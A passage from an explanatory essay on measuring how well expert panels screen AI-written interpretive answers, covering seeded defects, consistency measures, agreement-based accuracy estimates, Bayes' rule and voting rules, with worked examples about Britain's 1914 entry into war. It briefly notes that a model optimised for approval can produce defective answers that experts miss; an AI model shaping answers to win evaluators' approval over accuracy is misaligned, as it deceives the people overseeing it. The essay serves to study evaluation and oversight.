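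Hershcovich and colleagues propose that experts make three separate judgements. They first look for identifiable errors, such as invented evidence. Next they judge how well the answer connects accurate evidence to its interpretation and deals with alternatives. Finally they rate how plausible they find the interpretation. The organiser keeps every expert's judgements and explanations instead of replacing them with the majority's verdict, because the popularity of a reading does not show how well it is supported.

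For this kind of screen, grading each reading separately is better, whether the readings can coexist, as in the Blixen example, or exclude each other. Experts may divide probability between mutually exclusive readings according to their relative plausibility, but this conflicts with Baron's understanding of plausibility. If a historian has to divide 100% between the pretext account and its opposite, raising one lowers the other, even if she thinks both are entirely reasonable.

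Asking the historian to judge the support separately is useful because she may find the pretext account plausible for better reasons than the ones in the answer. If she can only pass or reject the answer, the organiser will credit the AI system with arguments she supplied herself. With two judgements, she can call the account reasonable and its support poor.

Hershcovich and colleagues also suggest keeping a simple record for each interpretation that lists the question and available materials, the proposed reading, the passages cited, the assumptions about context, how these connect, and what might change the account. They warn against forcing the AI answers themselves into a rigid template, because this could reward systems for filling in boxes at length. Their proposal is untested, and they say researchers still need to establish whether experts can separate their agreement with an interpretation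 from how well it is supported, and do so reliably enough to evaluate models this way.

### A completed response form

The form below combines these choices. The historian in it is imaginary, but she relies on a real private letter that Asquith wrote to his friend Venetia Stanley on 2 August, two days before the invasion. In it he listed the considerations that mattered to him, including both the danger of France being "wiped out as a Great Power" and Britain's obligations to Belgium.

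| Item | Response |
|---|---|
| Version shown | Edited text with two factual errors corrected and one invalid inference removed; author hidden |
| Expert's field | The Liberal Party, 1900–1918 |
| Expert's own position | Belgium mattered greatly to most ministers |
| First verdict, before the evidence file | Clearly reasonable |
| Verdict after the evidence file | Just reasonable |
| Fear of German domination moved the Cabinet | Clearly reasonable |
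| Belgium was chiefly a pretext | Just reasonable |
| The invasion gave hesitant ministers a respectable reason to stay | Clearly reasonable |
| How well does the answer support its account? | Poorly; the only document it uses is by people outside the Cabinet |
| Do you agree with the account? | No |
| Reason for the verdict | Asquith mentions Belgium in a private letter, where he had no need of a pretext. But he mentions France too, and other ministers may have cared less about Belgium than he did. |
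| What would change the verdict? | Private letters from several hesitant ministers saying that only Belgium had persuaded them |
| Any part on which you abstain? | None |
| Who do you think wrote the answer? | Can't tell |
| Verdict after discussion | Just reasonable |
| What the discussion changed | She had taken "pretext" to mean that ministers were lying; she now takes it to mean that Belgium alone would not have moved them |

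## Measuring the experts when there is no answer key

The historian's form records what she thought of the answer about Belgium, but not how often her verdicts are right. An organiser needs to know how many defective answers she passes and how many sound ones she rejects. Neither figure is useful alone, because an expert who rejects everything never passes a defective answer but also rejects every sound one.

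Nobody can directly count an expert's errors on the answers that most need screening. Every workaround requires measuring the expert on something else, or measuring something other than accuracy, and then assuming that the result carries over to those answers.

### Seeded answers

The most direct approach is to hide *seeded answers*, whose quality the organiser already knows, among the others. Suppose a research assistant plants defects in 40 answers about Britain's entry into the First World War, and the historian passes 12 of them. Her estimated false pass rate is 30%, but chance may have made this estimate higher or lower than her true rate.

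The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. At the 95% level, it contains every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from that possible true rate. For 12 out of 40, it runs from about 18% to 45%, so the organiser still can't tell whether the historian misses a fifth of defective answers or nearly half. With 48 passes out of 160, the interval would narrow to about 23% to 38%. Even if she passed none of the 40, her true rate could be nearly 9%.

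Adding more experts doesn't solve this problem. Five historians who each judge the same 40 answers produce 200 verdicts, but if the same few answers mislead all five, the organiser has still learned about only 40 answers.

The overall rate can also hide a large difference between skills. If half of the planted defects are anachronisms and half are badly weighed causes, the historian's 12 passes might be 1 anachronism and 11 badly weighed causes. Her false pass rates would then be 5% and 55%, and their Wilson intervals (about 1% to 24% and 34% to 74%) don't overlap. The organiser should record the type of each defect and plant enough of each type to measure them separately.

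Measured rates also help in choosing between experts, but only if the differences between them last. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, point out that combining experts' judgements without regard to their performance assumes that such differences are due to chance, an assumption they call the Random Expert Hypothesis. An organiser can roughly check this by splitting the seeded answers in half at random and seeing whether the experts who did best on one half also did best on the other.

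The organiser also needs sound seeded answers. Published work that specialists respect is a good source, and an editor can rewrite it to match the rest of the batch. The experts may recognise the work, so the organiser should ask them afterwards whether they did.

A bigger problem is that someone has to know that a planted defect is really a defect. This is easy if an answer contains the claim that Asquith's ministers went to war to save democracy from totalitarianism, a word that dates from the 1920s. It's much harder if the answer merely gives too much weight to party politics. Other historians would have to label it defective, and the organiser would then be measuring whether the panel agrees with those historians. Seeded answers therefore work best for the faults that are easiest to define.

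Planted defects may also be easier to spot than real ones. If an editor inserts a false motive into a good essay, the rest of the argument may contradict it, whereas a model that starts from a false motive can build the whole essay around it. And if training has taught models to avoid the faults people notice, the remaining faults will be the ones people tend to miss. So the historian's 30% is more likely to be too low than too high.

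Organisers can partly test this by collecting real AI answers that later research showed to be defective. If the historian passes 30% of the answers with planted defects but 60% of the collected answers, the planted defects were too easy to spot. The collection won't include defects that nobody has found, though, and these are presumably the hardest to see.

### Results that somebody already knows

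Historians sometimes get an answer key late, when an archive opens or a family publishes a diary. An organiser can collect their verdicts on an AI answer beforehand and then compare them with the new documents. Withholding a known document from the evidence file is quicker, but it works only if the experts haven't read it, and a well-chosen panel on the 1914 Cabinet, for example, will already know Asquith's letters to Venetia Stanley.

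Documents also rarely settle how much a cause mattered, so a historian's skill at predicting the contents of letters may not be the skill the organiser needs.

Researchers can create many test questions at once by altering published results. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) built a test called BrainBench this way in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. They took abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* had published in 2023 and wrote a second version of each, with the same background and methods but a different result. For example, they might swap the roles of two brain regions or change "decreases" to "increases". The test-taker had to pick the original. The main set contained 200 pairs written by neuroscientists.

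The 171 neuroscientists who passed the researchers' checks were mostly doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and academic staff. They chose correctly 63.4% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They would have got the same score by recognising the right result in about 27 of every 100 pairs and guessing on the rest. When the researchers counted only the answers from people in the top fifth for self-reported expertise on the item, accuracy rose to just 66.2%.

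Language models averaged 81.4%. The researchers took each model's choice to be the version to which it assigned the higher average probability per word or word fragment. These were early models, some very small by today's standards, so we can't infer much about current AI from the comparison. The neuroscientists' score is still useful, since there's no reason to think people have become much better at this since 2024.

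Neuroscientists' judgements of plausibility may still be useful despite their score of 63.4% on BrainBench, which measures how well experts can tell what happened from what might have happened. Luo and colleagues wanted altered abstracts that were factually wrong but still coherent, so a good neuroscientist might correctly consider both versions reasonable before seeing the data. The score is discouraging if the organiser wants experts to judge truth, but it has little bearing on how well they judge conformity to the norms of the discipline, because the altered abstracts mostly don't break those norms.

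Having people choose between two versions also removes the effect of differences in leniency. Someone who would pass nearly any abstract can still say which of two is more likely to be real. This allows a fair comparison of how well people tell the versions apart, but an organiser can't learn from it how many defective answers they would pass.

The neuroscientists were right more often when they were more confident, which is better than findings on other experts' confidence would suggest, though they were not necessarily right 90% of the time when they felt 90% sure. An organiser could run the same check on a panel's seeded answers to find out whether ratings of "clearly reasonable" are right more often than ratings of "just reasonable".

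A high score on such a test may not reflect the kind of understanding the organiser is looking for. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on scientific text written backwards also did very well on BrainBench. These models had evidently learned statistical patterns that don't depend on reading the way humans do.

BrainBench is also a good source of advice on planting defects. Luo and colleagues had GPT-4 write another 100 pairs, and their instructions list what had gone wrong in earlier attempts. Some edits changed one sentence but left a later one that gave the original result away, so an expert could catch them by proofreading. Others altered a detail that hardly mattered. Luo and colleagues also told GPT-4 to avoid changes that could be true anyway. For instance, if a study mentions activity in one brain region, the neighbouring region may have been active too.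 A historian who passes an answer altered in this way hasn't made a mistake.

### Questions with several right answers

Historical questions often have more than one good answer, so it would be unfair to mark everything except the original text's answer as wrong. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) deals with this problem in a test of how well language models represent the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. The test has 866 questions based on 187 texts from the period, including diaries, trial records, textbooks and novels. Each question specifies a context, such as a religious periodical published in New York in 1903, and the model's answer has to fit it.

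The researchers compare a model's answer with genuine passages and with wrong answers, which they call distractors. Some distractors are anachronistic. One question asks what a 1924 radio textbook would give as the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna. The distractors are real advantages, but nobody had such an antenna until the 1940s, so the correct response is that there is insufficient information. Another question asks what a US Army engineer might have said in 1861 about new smooth-bore guns. In one distractor, a language model wrote with too much certainty that rifled guns would eventually replace them.

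Other distractors come from the right period but the wrong person. When the question is how an Indian nationalist historian would have judged Macaulay's role in bringing Western education to India, one distractor comes from a colonial government report. A British official might well have given that answer at the time.

About a tenth of the questions have several accepted answers, either from different parts of one book or different members of a group. The researchers use these to estimate how much good answers vary. For the hardest questions, an AI judge compares every pair of reference answers, and a statistical model turns the results into a scale, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses. The researchers then leave out one genuine answer at a time, score it as if a model had written it, and set the scale so that a typical genuine answer gets 90 out of 100. On questions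 that asked models to write a passage for a given context, the best model scored 71.7.

An organiser can borrow this idea by including two or three sound answers to the same question among those the experts judge. An expert who passes only one of them may be enforcing her own view instead of judging plausibility.

Chronologic is a test of models, and nobody has measured how well people do on it. The researchers asked six human judges to choose the better answer in 90 pairs, with two judges for each pair. The two judges agreed on 66.7% of the pairs, and the AI-based ranking agreed with them about as often (68.9%). The researchers had deliberately included many close pairs, so agreement on a normal batch should be higher. They also report from earlier work that readers can tell genuine historical passages from AI imitations side by side, but can't necessarily rate a passage on its own. A plausibility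 screen usually shows experts one answer at a time, so good results on pairs may overstate how well a panel will do in use.

Chronologic also provides evidence that how convincing a wrong answer is depends strongly on how it was made. On the hardest questions, the AI judge preferred distractors that human editors had marked as partly valid to the model's own answer in 69% of comparisons. The figure was 35% for other distractors written by language models, 24% for those written by hand, and 20% for passages from other real sources. These are an AI judge's comparisons, not experts' verdicts, but a historian's false pass rate could easily vary as much with the kind of defect.

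In another experiment, the researchers gave the model GPT-5.4 the right questions with the wrong contexts, and its score on writing tasks fell from 68.0 to 54.3. Organisers could test experts in a similar way by taking a good account of one minister's motives and attributing it to a colleague with different views. The prose would be just as good, so a historian who still accepts the account probably isn't judging whether it fits the colleague.

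### Asking the same expert twice

An organiser who has no answers of known quality can still check whether an expert agrees with herself. Suppose she judges 100 answers, judges them again two months later, and reverses 20 of her verdicts. If the answers and the standard stayed the same, at least 20 of her 200 verdicts are wrong, so her accuracy over the two sittings is at most 90%.

Consistency is easy to fake by passing everything. The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau therefore proposed a measure that also requires experts to treat different cases differently, in *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003). The Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau ratio, or CWS, is:

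CWS = discrimination ÷ inconsistency

Discrimination is how much an expert's ratings vary between answers, and inconsistency is how much they vary when she rates the same answer again. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, calculate both as mean squares, a standard measure of variation.

In this invented example, three judges rate four answers twice, from 1 (clearly unreasonable) to 4 (clearly reasonable):

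| Judge | Sound answer A | Sound answer B | Defective answer C | Defective answer D | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 4, 4 | 3, 4 | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 17.3 |
| Backwards | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 4, 4 | 17.3 |
| Erratic | 4, 2 | 3, 4 | 2, 1 | 1, 3 | 1.3 |

The careful judge's average ratings for the four answers are 4, 3.5, 1.5 and 1, and her overall average is 2.5. To find her discrimination, we square each answer's distance from 2.5, add the squares to get 6.5, multiply by two (the number of ratings per answer), and divide by three (one less than the number of answers). This gives 4.33. To find her inconsistency, we square each rating's distance from her average for that answer, add the squares to get 1, and divide by four (the number of answers). This gives 0.25. Dividing her discrimination by her inconsistency gives 17.3.

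The backwards judge is wrong every time but gets the same score. If ratings of 3 and 4 count as passes, the erratic judge gets six of eight verdicts right, yet her CWS is far lower. A real expert could resemble the backwards judge if she consistently rewarded confident writing and the defective answers were the confidently written ones.

Weiss and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They describe a high CWS as necessary for good judgement but not sufficient, because someone who consistently responds to an irrelevant feature can also score highly. They also tested the measure on tasks with known answers. The rank correlation between CWS and accuracy was 0.46 for 20 students doing mental arithmetic under time pressure and 0.68 for 12 golfers putting towards a target. These are respectable results for a measure that ignores the right answers, but measuring how close each person came to the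 group's average did better, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.89.

Weiss and colleagues suggest that consensus works well when people are reasonably good at the task. Everyone who adds two numbers aims for the same total, so their errors tend to cancel out. But historians judging an essay may all have learned from the same textbook, in which case they may share errors that don't cancel out.

It is also harder to test consistency with essays than with sums, because an expert who remembers an answer may repeat her verdict from memory and look more consistent than she is. The organiser can wait several weeks and mix the repeated answers with new ones. Rewording the answers would disguise them better, but an expert might then change her verdict because of the new wording. On a four-point scale, an expert may also repeat every rating exactly, which leaves CWS undefined because it divides by her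 inconsistency. CWS is more useful with a large batch or a finer scale.

### Working out accuracy from agreement

Experts' agreement with each other can be used to estimate their error rates, even when nobody knows who is right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for medical records, where several people may record the same fact about a patient. It estimates how often each person makes each kind of error.

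The calculation starts with a guess about which answers are sound, perhaps from a majority vote, and uses it to estimate each expert's error rates. It then re-estimates how likely each answer is to be sound, giving more weight to the experts who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

A simple case shows why this can work. Suppose three judges pass or reject the same answers, and each is equally accurate on sound and defective ones. Two judges agree when they are both right or both wrong. If their accuracies are *a*₁ and *a*₂ and their errors are independent, then:

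agreement = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)

Rearranging this gives:

2 × agreement − 1 = (2*a*₁ − 1)(2*a*₂ − 1)

We can call 2*a* − 1 a judge's edge. It is 0 for someone who tosses a coin and 1 for someone who is always right. The equation lets us find the product of two judges' edges from how often they agree.

Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the answers, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%. The products of their edges are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. If we multiply the two products that involve judge 1 and divide by the third, the other judges' edges cancel out and leave the square of judge 1's edge:

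0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24 = 0.64

Her edge is therefore 0.8, so her accuracy is 90%. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives the other two judges edges of 0.6 and 0.4, or accuracies of 80% and 70%. We calculated all three accuracies without knowing whether any of the answers were sound.

This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the judges do better than chance. It is needed because 0.64 also has a negative square root, so judges with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree as often as judges with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. The assumption is usually reasonable for a panel of trained historians, but it could fail if the defective answers were better written than the sound ones.

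The other assumption, that the judges' errors are independent, is much less safe. Suppose judges 2 and 3 had the same supervisor and learned to trust the same kind of argument. Their accuracies are still 80% and 70%, but they are now both wrong on 15% of the answers instead of 6%, which raises their agreement to 80%. Judge 1's agreement with each of them stays the same.

| Errors of judges 2 and 3 | Agreement, 1 and 2 | Agreement, 1 and 3 | Agreement, 2 and 3 | Estimated accuracy, judge 1 | Estimated accuracy, judge 2 | Estimated accuracy, judge 3 |
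|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 74% | 66% | 62% | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Partly shared | 74% | 66% | 80% | 75% | 97% | 82% |

The method now rates the best judge as the worst because it treats the shared error as skill. An organiser who relied on it would give that judge the least weight instead of the most.

Three judges' agreement rates can't reveal this problem, because they are just enough to calculate the three accuracies and leave no data to test the assumptions. Adding a fourth judge allows a partial test. If errors are independent, the edge product for judges 1 and 2 multiplied by the one for judges 3 and 4 should equal the product for 1 and 3 multiplied by the one for 2 and 4. A large mismatch would suggest that some judges share errors. But the two results may still match closely if all four judges share the same blind spot.

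Experts' judgements are often very similar. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* cites correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. Some of this similarity is harmless, since experts who are right will agree. An organiser would need to know how much of the agreement comes from experts being right and how much from shared mistakes, but the correlations don't show this.

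Small batches can make these estimates unreliable even when the judges' errors are independent. With 100 answers, judges 2 and 3 could easily happen to agree on 55% instead of 62%, and the same calculation would then give judge 1 an accuracy of 112%.

Dawid and Skene's method also assumes that every answer is either sound or defective. If historians disagree about an account because they belong to different schools, the method counts the disagreement as error by one side, and that tends to be the smaller school. This makes it unsuitable for ranking a panel chosen for its range of views. It is more useful for finding an expert whose verdicts are almost unrelated to anyone else's, so that the organiser can ask that person why.

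### Answers that are more popular than expected

Sometimes only a minority of the panel knows the decisive fact. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed finding such cases by asking people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. The method selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because they know it's a large, historic city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect most people to say yes. "No" therefore gets more votes than people predicted, which makes it the *surprisingly popular* answer. Confidence doesn't help identify the right answer here, because people on both sides were about equally sure.

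To see why this might work in general, suppose 60% of people would say Philadelphia is the capital if it weren't, and 90% would if it were. People who know these figures, but don't know whether Philadelphia is the capital, will predict something between 60% and 90%. If it isn't the capital, about 60% will say it is, which is below the predictions.

The researchers tried the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting overall, with 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. The art prices show most clearly how the method can help experts. Professionals know that expensive works are rare, so they hesitate to call any one work expensive. The average professional had a 30% chance of valuing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only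 10% of the time. The method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high valuation from 50% to about 25%.

Prelec and colleagues say that the method can also handle historical disputes and other claims that nobody can verify. But their mathematical proof assumes a very large group of people who reason perfectly about probability, know how opinion would divide if each answer were correct, and receive their private evidence independently. Even then, the method finds only the best answer given the evidence the group has. All of their experiments used questions with known answers, so there is no direct evidence that the method works on questions without them.

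In a plausibility screen, the organiser could ask each historian what percentage of the panel will pass the answer. Suppose 80% pass it and expect 95% to do so, while the other 20% reject it and expect 80% to pass it. The average prediction is that 92% will pass it and 8% will reject it, so rejection, at 20%, is surprisingly popular. The dissenters may have noticed that the answer misuses a letter, or they may belong to a small school of thought that their colleagues forgot about. The method would select rejection in both cases. In Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, Prelec describes some evidence as widely known and some as concentrated in small groups, but mistaken doctrines can also be concentrated in small groups.

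A typical panel is also too small for the percentages to mean much, since one vote out of six moves the result by 17 points. It is still worth asking experts on the response form how they expect the others to vote. If a historian rejects an answer and correctly expects everyone else to accept it, the organiser should read her reasons before counting the votes.

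## Working out what a pass or a rejection is worth

Suppose an organiser has 100 AI answers about why Britain entered the First World War, 60 sound and 40 defective. Judging by her record on seeded answers, a historian passes 90% of sound answers and 30% of defective ones. She therefore passes 54 sound answers and 12 defective ones, so 82% of her 66 passes are sound. Of the 34 answers she rejects, 6 (18%) are sound.

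It's tempting to think that if she passes 90% of sound answers, an answer she passes must have a 90% chance of being sound. But that chance also depends on how many defective answers she lets through, and so on how many there were to begin with. Bayes' rule combines these figures:

chance that a passed answer is sound = *ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *p* is the share of all answers that are sound, *s* is the share of sound answers the expert passes, and *f* is the share of defective answers she passes.

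The rule is easier to use with odds. At the start there are 1.5 sound answers for every defective one. A pass multiplies these odds by *s* ÷ *f*, which is 3, giving 4.5 to 1, or an 82% chance that the answer is sound. A rejection multiplies them by (1 − *s*) ÷ (1 − *f*), which is one seventh, so this historian's rejections are stronger evidence than her passes.

| Sound answers among the 100 | Answers she passes | Share of passes that are sound | Answers she rejects | Share of rejections that are sound |
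|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36 | 25% | 64 | 2% |
| 30 | 48 | 56% | 52 | 6% |
| 60 | 66 | 82% | 34 | 18% |
| 90 | 84 | 96% | 16 | 56% |

The historian is equally skilled in every row, but if the model is poor, most of the answers she passes are defective. If the model is very good, an organiser who discards the answers she rejects loses more sound answers than defective ones.

In practice, nobody tells the organiser how many answers are sound. They can estimate it from the share that the historian passes:

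*p* = (share passed − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

With 66% passed, this gives the correct 60%. But the estimate is only as accurate as the error rates. With only 40 defective seeded answers, the historian's false pass rate could be anywhere from 18% to 45%. By the same calculation, the share of her passes that are sound would be 91% at the lower rate and 64% at the higher one, even if we treat the other figures as exact.

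The starting share of good answers also depends on the standard used. Perhaps 60 of the answers meet the norms of the discipline but only 20 are true. Even if the historian spotted falsehood as well as she spots bad scholarship, which is unlikely, only 43% of the answers she passed would be true. Her error rates may not hold for another model's answers, because a model optimised for approval can produce defective answers that are harder to catch.

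### Adding a second expert

The organiser now asks a second historian and keeps only the answers that both historians pass. The value of her opinion depends on how she judges the 54 sound and 12 defective answers that the first historian passed.

| What the second historian does | Sound answers kept | Defective answers kept | Share of kept answers that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the same error rates, with independent errors | 48.6 | 3.6 | 93% |
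| Passes 95% of the sound answers and 70% of the defective ones that the first passed | 51.3 | 8.4 | 86% |
| Always repeats the first historian's verdict | 54 | 12 | 82% |

An independent second pass triples the odds again. In the middle row it multiplies them by only about 1.4.

The result is likely to be close to the middle row if the historians have had similar training. The 12 defective answers that reach the second historian aren't a random selection, because the first historian has already passed them. They may repeat an account that both women learned as students and that later research has undermined. Some defects are also hard for anyone to spot, so even historians with different training will share some errors. But the second historian has read different archives and makes her own careless mistakes, so her verdicts won't all match the first historian's.

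If both historians have the same overall error rates, they agree on 72% of the answers when their errors are independent and on 87% in the middle row, even though the pair in the middle row is the weaker check.

If the historians' errors are independent, the chance that an answer is sound falls from 60% to 39% when one historian passes it and the other rejects it. It falls because a rejection from these historians is stronger evidence than a pass.

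### How far expert reviewers agree and err together

Academic peer review provides the most evidence on how much experts agree. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average reliability was 0.34, where 1 means that ratings differed only because the manuscripts did, and 0 means that the manuscript made no difference to the rating.

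Reviewers of grant applications do no better. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders for *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026). The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the funders. Reaching 0.75, which researchers commonly call good, would take 8 to 14 reviewers per application. Reviewers whom the funders had chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed more than general panel members did, the opposite of what Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted.

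The Norwegian study also found the most disagreement in the humanities, measured by how far reviewers of the same application were from their average. *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) found that reliability at the Austrian Science Fund was highest in the humanities, at 0.32 compared with 0.26 overall. The two results are compatible because reliability also depends on how much the applications differ from each other, and the Austrian humanities proposals differed a great deal. The Austrian figures imply that reviewers of the same proposal also disagreed somewhat more in the humanities than in the natural sciences. A panel of historians may therefore look more or less reliable depending on how varied the batch of proposals is.

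In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, had two committees independently review the same 166 papers. According to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), both committees accepted 22 papers, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43. If they had chosen the same numbers of papers at random, they would have agreed on about 11 acceptances.

These results make it very unlikely that a second expert will just repeat the first. They don't show that experts' errors are independent, because nobody knew which papers and proposals were actually good. Reviewers can disagree about most submissions and still all miss the same flaw.

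Researchers have measured shared errors more directly in AI systems that act as judges, using questions with reference answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related, and counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, where 0 means that one judge's error says nothing about another's. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

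effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

*k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. The nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges of the same kind could not raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges with the same accuracy.

The figure varies between panels. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling products for online shops, errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Historians from different schools might also share fewer errors than historians from the same one. But this isn't guaranteed, since each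 of the three most strongly correlated pairs in Kohli's panel combined judges from different companies.

If the two historians' errors correlated at 0.39, about 88% of the answers they both passed would be sound. The middle row of the earlier table assumes a stronger correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.6.

People may share fewer errors than AI judges do. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth about 4 to 6 independent ones. But those annotators weren't experts, and the estimate treats them as interchangeable, so it would miss any errors that two particular people share because of their training. The middle row is still a sensible assumption for two historians with similar backgrounds, as long as the organiser remembers that it's a guess. Seeded answers don't improve that guess much unless there are a lot of them. If the second historian passes 8 of the 12 defective answers that fooled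 the first, the true rate at which she passes such answers could be from about 39% to 86%.

### When disagreement is noise

Hesselberg and colleagues use a classification of noise by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, and an organiser can look for each type in a panel's verdicts:

- *Level noise.* Some experts are generally more lenient than others. If one historian passes 80% of a batch and another passes 40% of the same batch, the organiser should ask what each of them means by "unreasonable".
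- *Occasion noise.* The same expert might give a different verdict on another day. If historians reverse their own verdicts almost as often as they differ from each other, there is little reason to look for a deeper disagreement.
- *Pattern noise.* An expert may be harsh on particular kinds of answer. One historian might reject every account that stresses party politics, for example.

Replacing a few difficult reviewers probably won't help much. In the Norwegian data, stable differences between reviewers explained only 3.1% of the variation in how far reviews were from the average, while differences between applications explained 24.1%. If historians disagree much more about some answers than others, the organiser should check whether those answers are ambiguous, as "pretext" was in the 1914 example.

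Disagreement near the cut-off also deserves less attention than disagreement across the whole scale. Suppose three historians call an answer just reasonable and three call it just unreasonable. If we number the four options from 1 to 4, the average is 2.5. The average is the same if three call the answer clearly reasonable and three call it clearly unreasonable, but the second panel has a real dispute. This is one reason Hershcovich and colleagues want reports to distinguish each expert's own uncertainty from disagreement between experts.

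### When it marks rival schools

Apparent pattern noise can be a disagreement between schools of thought. The organiser can check by comparing the verdicts with the views the experts stated when they joined the panel. If the historians who think Belgium mattered most reject the pretext account and everyone else passes it, those historians probably won't change their minds if the organiser asks again next week.

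The scale of such disagreement in philosophy is well documented. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey in which 1,785 philosophers, 23% of those invited, answered 50 to 100 questions about their views.

| Question | Answers that philosophers accepted or leaned towards |
|---|---|
| Should one push a man off a footbridge to save five people? | No 56%, yes 22%, other 22% |
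| Should one switch a trolley from five people to one? | Yes 63%, no 13%, other 23% |
| Do we have free will? | Yes, even if physical causes fix what we do 59%; yes, but only because they don't 19%; no 11%; other 11% |
| Which approach to ethics is right? (More than one answer allowed) | Virtue ethics, which starts from good character 37%; deontology, which starts from duties 32%; consequentialism, which starts from results 31%; other 18% |
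| Is abortion in the first three months permissible? | Yes 82%, no 13%, other 5% |

Suppose an organiser draws five of these philosophers at random, asks whether they agree with an answer, and goes by the majority. The panel would reject an essay defending virtue ethics about 73% of the time, and essays defending deontology or consequentialism even more often. A screen based on agreement would therefore usually reject an essay defending any one of the three main approaches to ethics.

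The survey recorded which views philosophers accept, not which they find plausible, so we can't use it to predict the results of a plausibility screen. One question that comes close asked whether two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, and 70% said yes while 19% said no. So most philosophers accept the general idea behind passing an answer they disagree with, but we can't tell from this which answers they would pass. Even those who said no could pass a rival view, because people rarely have exactly the same evidence.

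Philosophers' views don't divide neatly into a few schools, so an organiser can't simply recruit one philosopher from each. Bourget and Chalmers found some strong correlations between answers, but only small clusters of related views. Belief in God was one of the two best predictors of philosophers' other answers, and it explained just 3.5% of the variation in them. An organiser therefore has to ask potential panellists for their views on the question at hand rather than infer them from a label such as "naturalist".

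The disagreement probably won't resolve with time either. Among the people who answered both the 2020 survey and one in 2009, the balance of opinion on most questions shifted by less than two percentage points. Individuals may have changed their views more than this, since changes in opposite directions cancel out.

### Keeping incompatible answers

If historians from both camps pass the pretext account and also pass its opposite, the organiser should keep both accounts. A pass is especially convincing when it comes from an expert who said they disagreed with the answer.

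The decision is harder if each camp passes only its own account. The organiser should read the reasons for each rejection, unless the experts are just passing whatever they agree with. Anyone can check a complaint that the answer misquotes Asquith. If the only complaint is that the answer underrates Belgium, it's better to keep both accounts, however many supporters each has, and report which historians objected to which.

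The organiser also has to be careful with Bayes' rule when two incompatible answers both pass. Each can have an 82% chance of being sound if "sound" means meeting the norms of the discipline, since both answers can do that. But if it means true, their chances can't add up to more than 100%. If exactly one is true and the historian's verdicts on them are independent, her passes cancel out, and each answer is as likely to be true as it was before she read them.

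### Majority vote, veto or the whole distribution

The organiser could keep an answer if most of the panel passes it, or let any one expert veto it. This table applies both rules to the original 100 answers. "Partly shared" means that all three experts give the same verdict on a random half of the answers because of their common training, and judge the rest independently.

| Rule | Errors | Sound answers kept | Defective answers kept | Share of kept answers that are sound |
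|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | – | 54 | 12 | 82% |
| Majority of three | Independent | 58 | 9 | 87% |
| Majority of three | Partly shared | 56 | 10 | 84% |
| Any of three can veto | Independent | 44 | 1 | 98% |
| Any of three can veto | Partly shared | 49 | 7 | 88% |

If experts make errors independently, a majority vote keeps more sound answers and fewer defective ones than a single expert does. But when schools of thought disagree, the vote tends to remove the smaller school's answers. It also overrules a historian who is the only one to notice that a letter is misdated.

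A veto lets that historian stop the answer, but it gives the same power to someone who rejects everything outside her own school. The answers that survive may be those too bland for anyone to object to. A veto also discards more good answers as the panel grows. With five independent experts, it would discard 25 of the 60 sound answers. If the experts share many of their errors, a veto protects much less than the organiser might expect. One compromise is to let a single expert stop an answer only by naming a fault that someone else can confirm.

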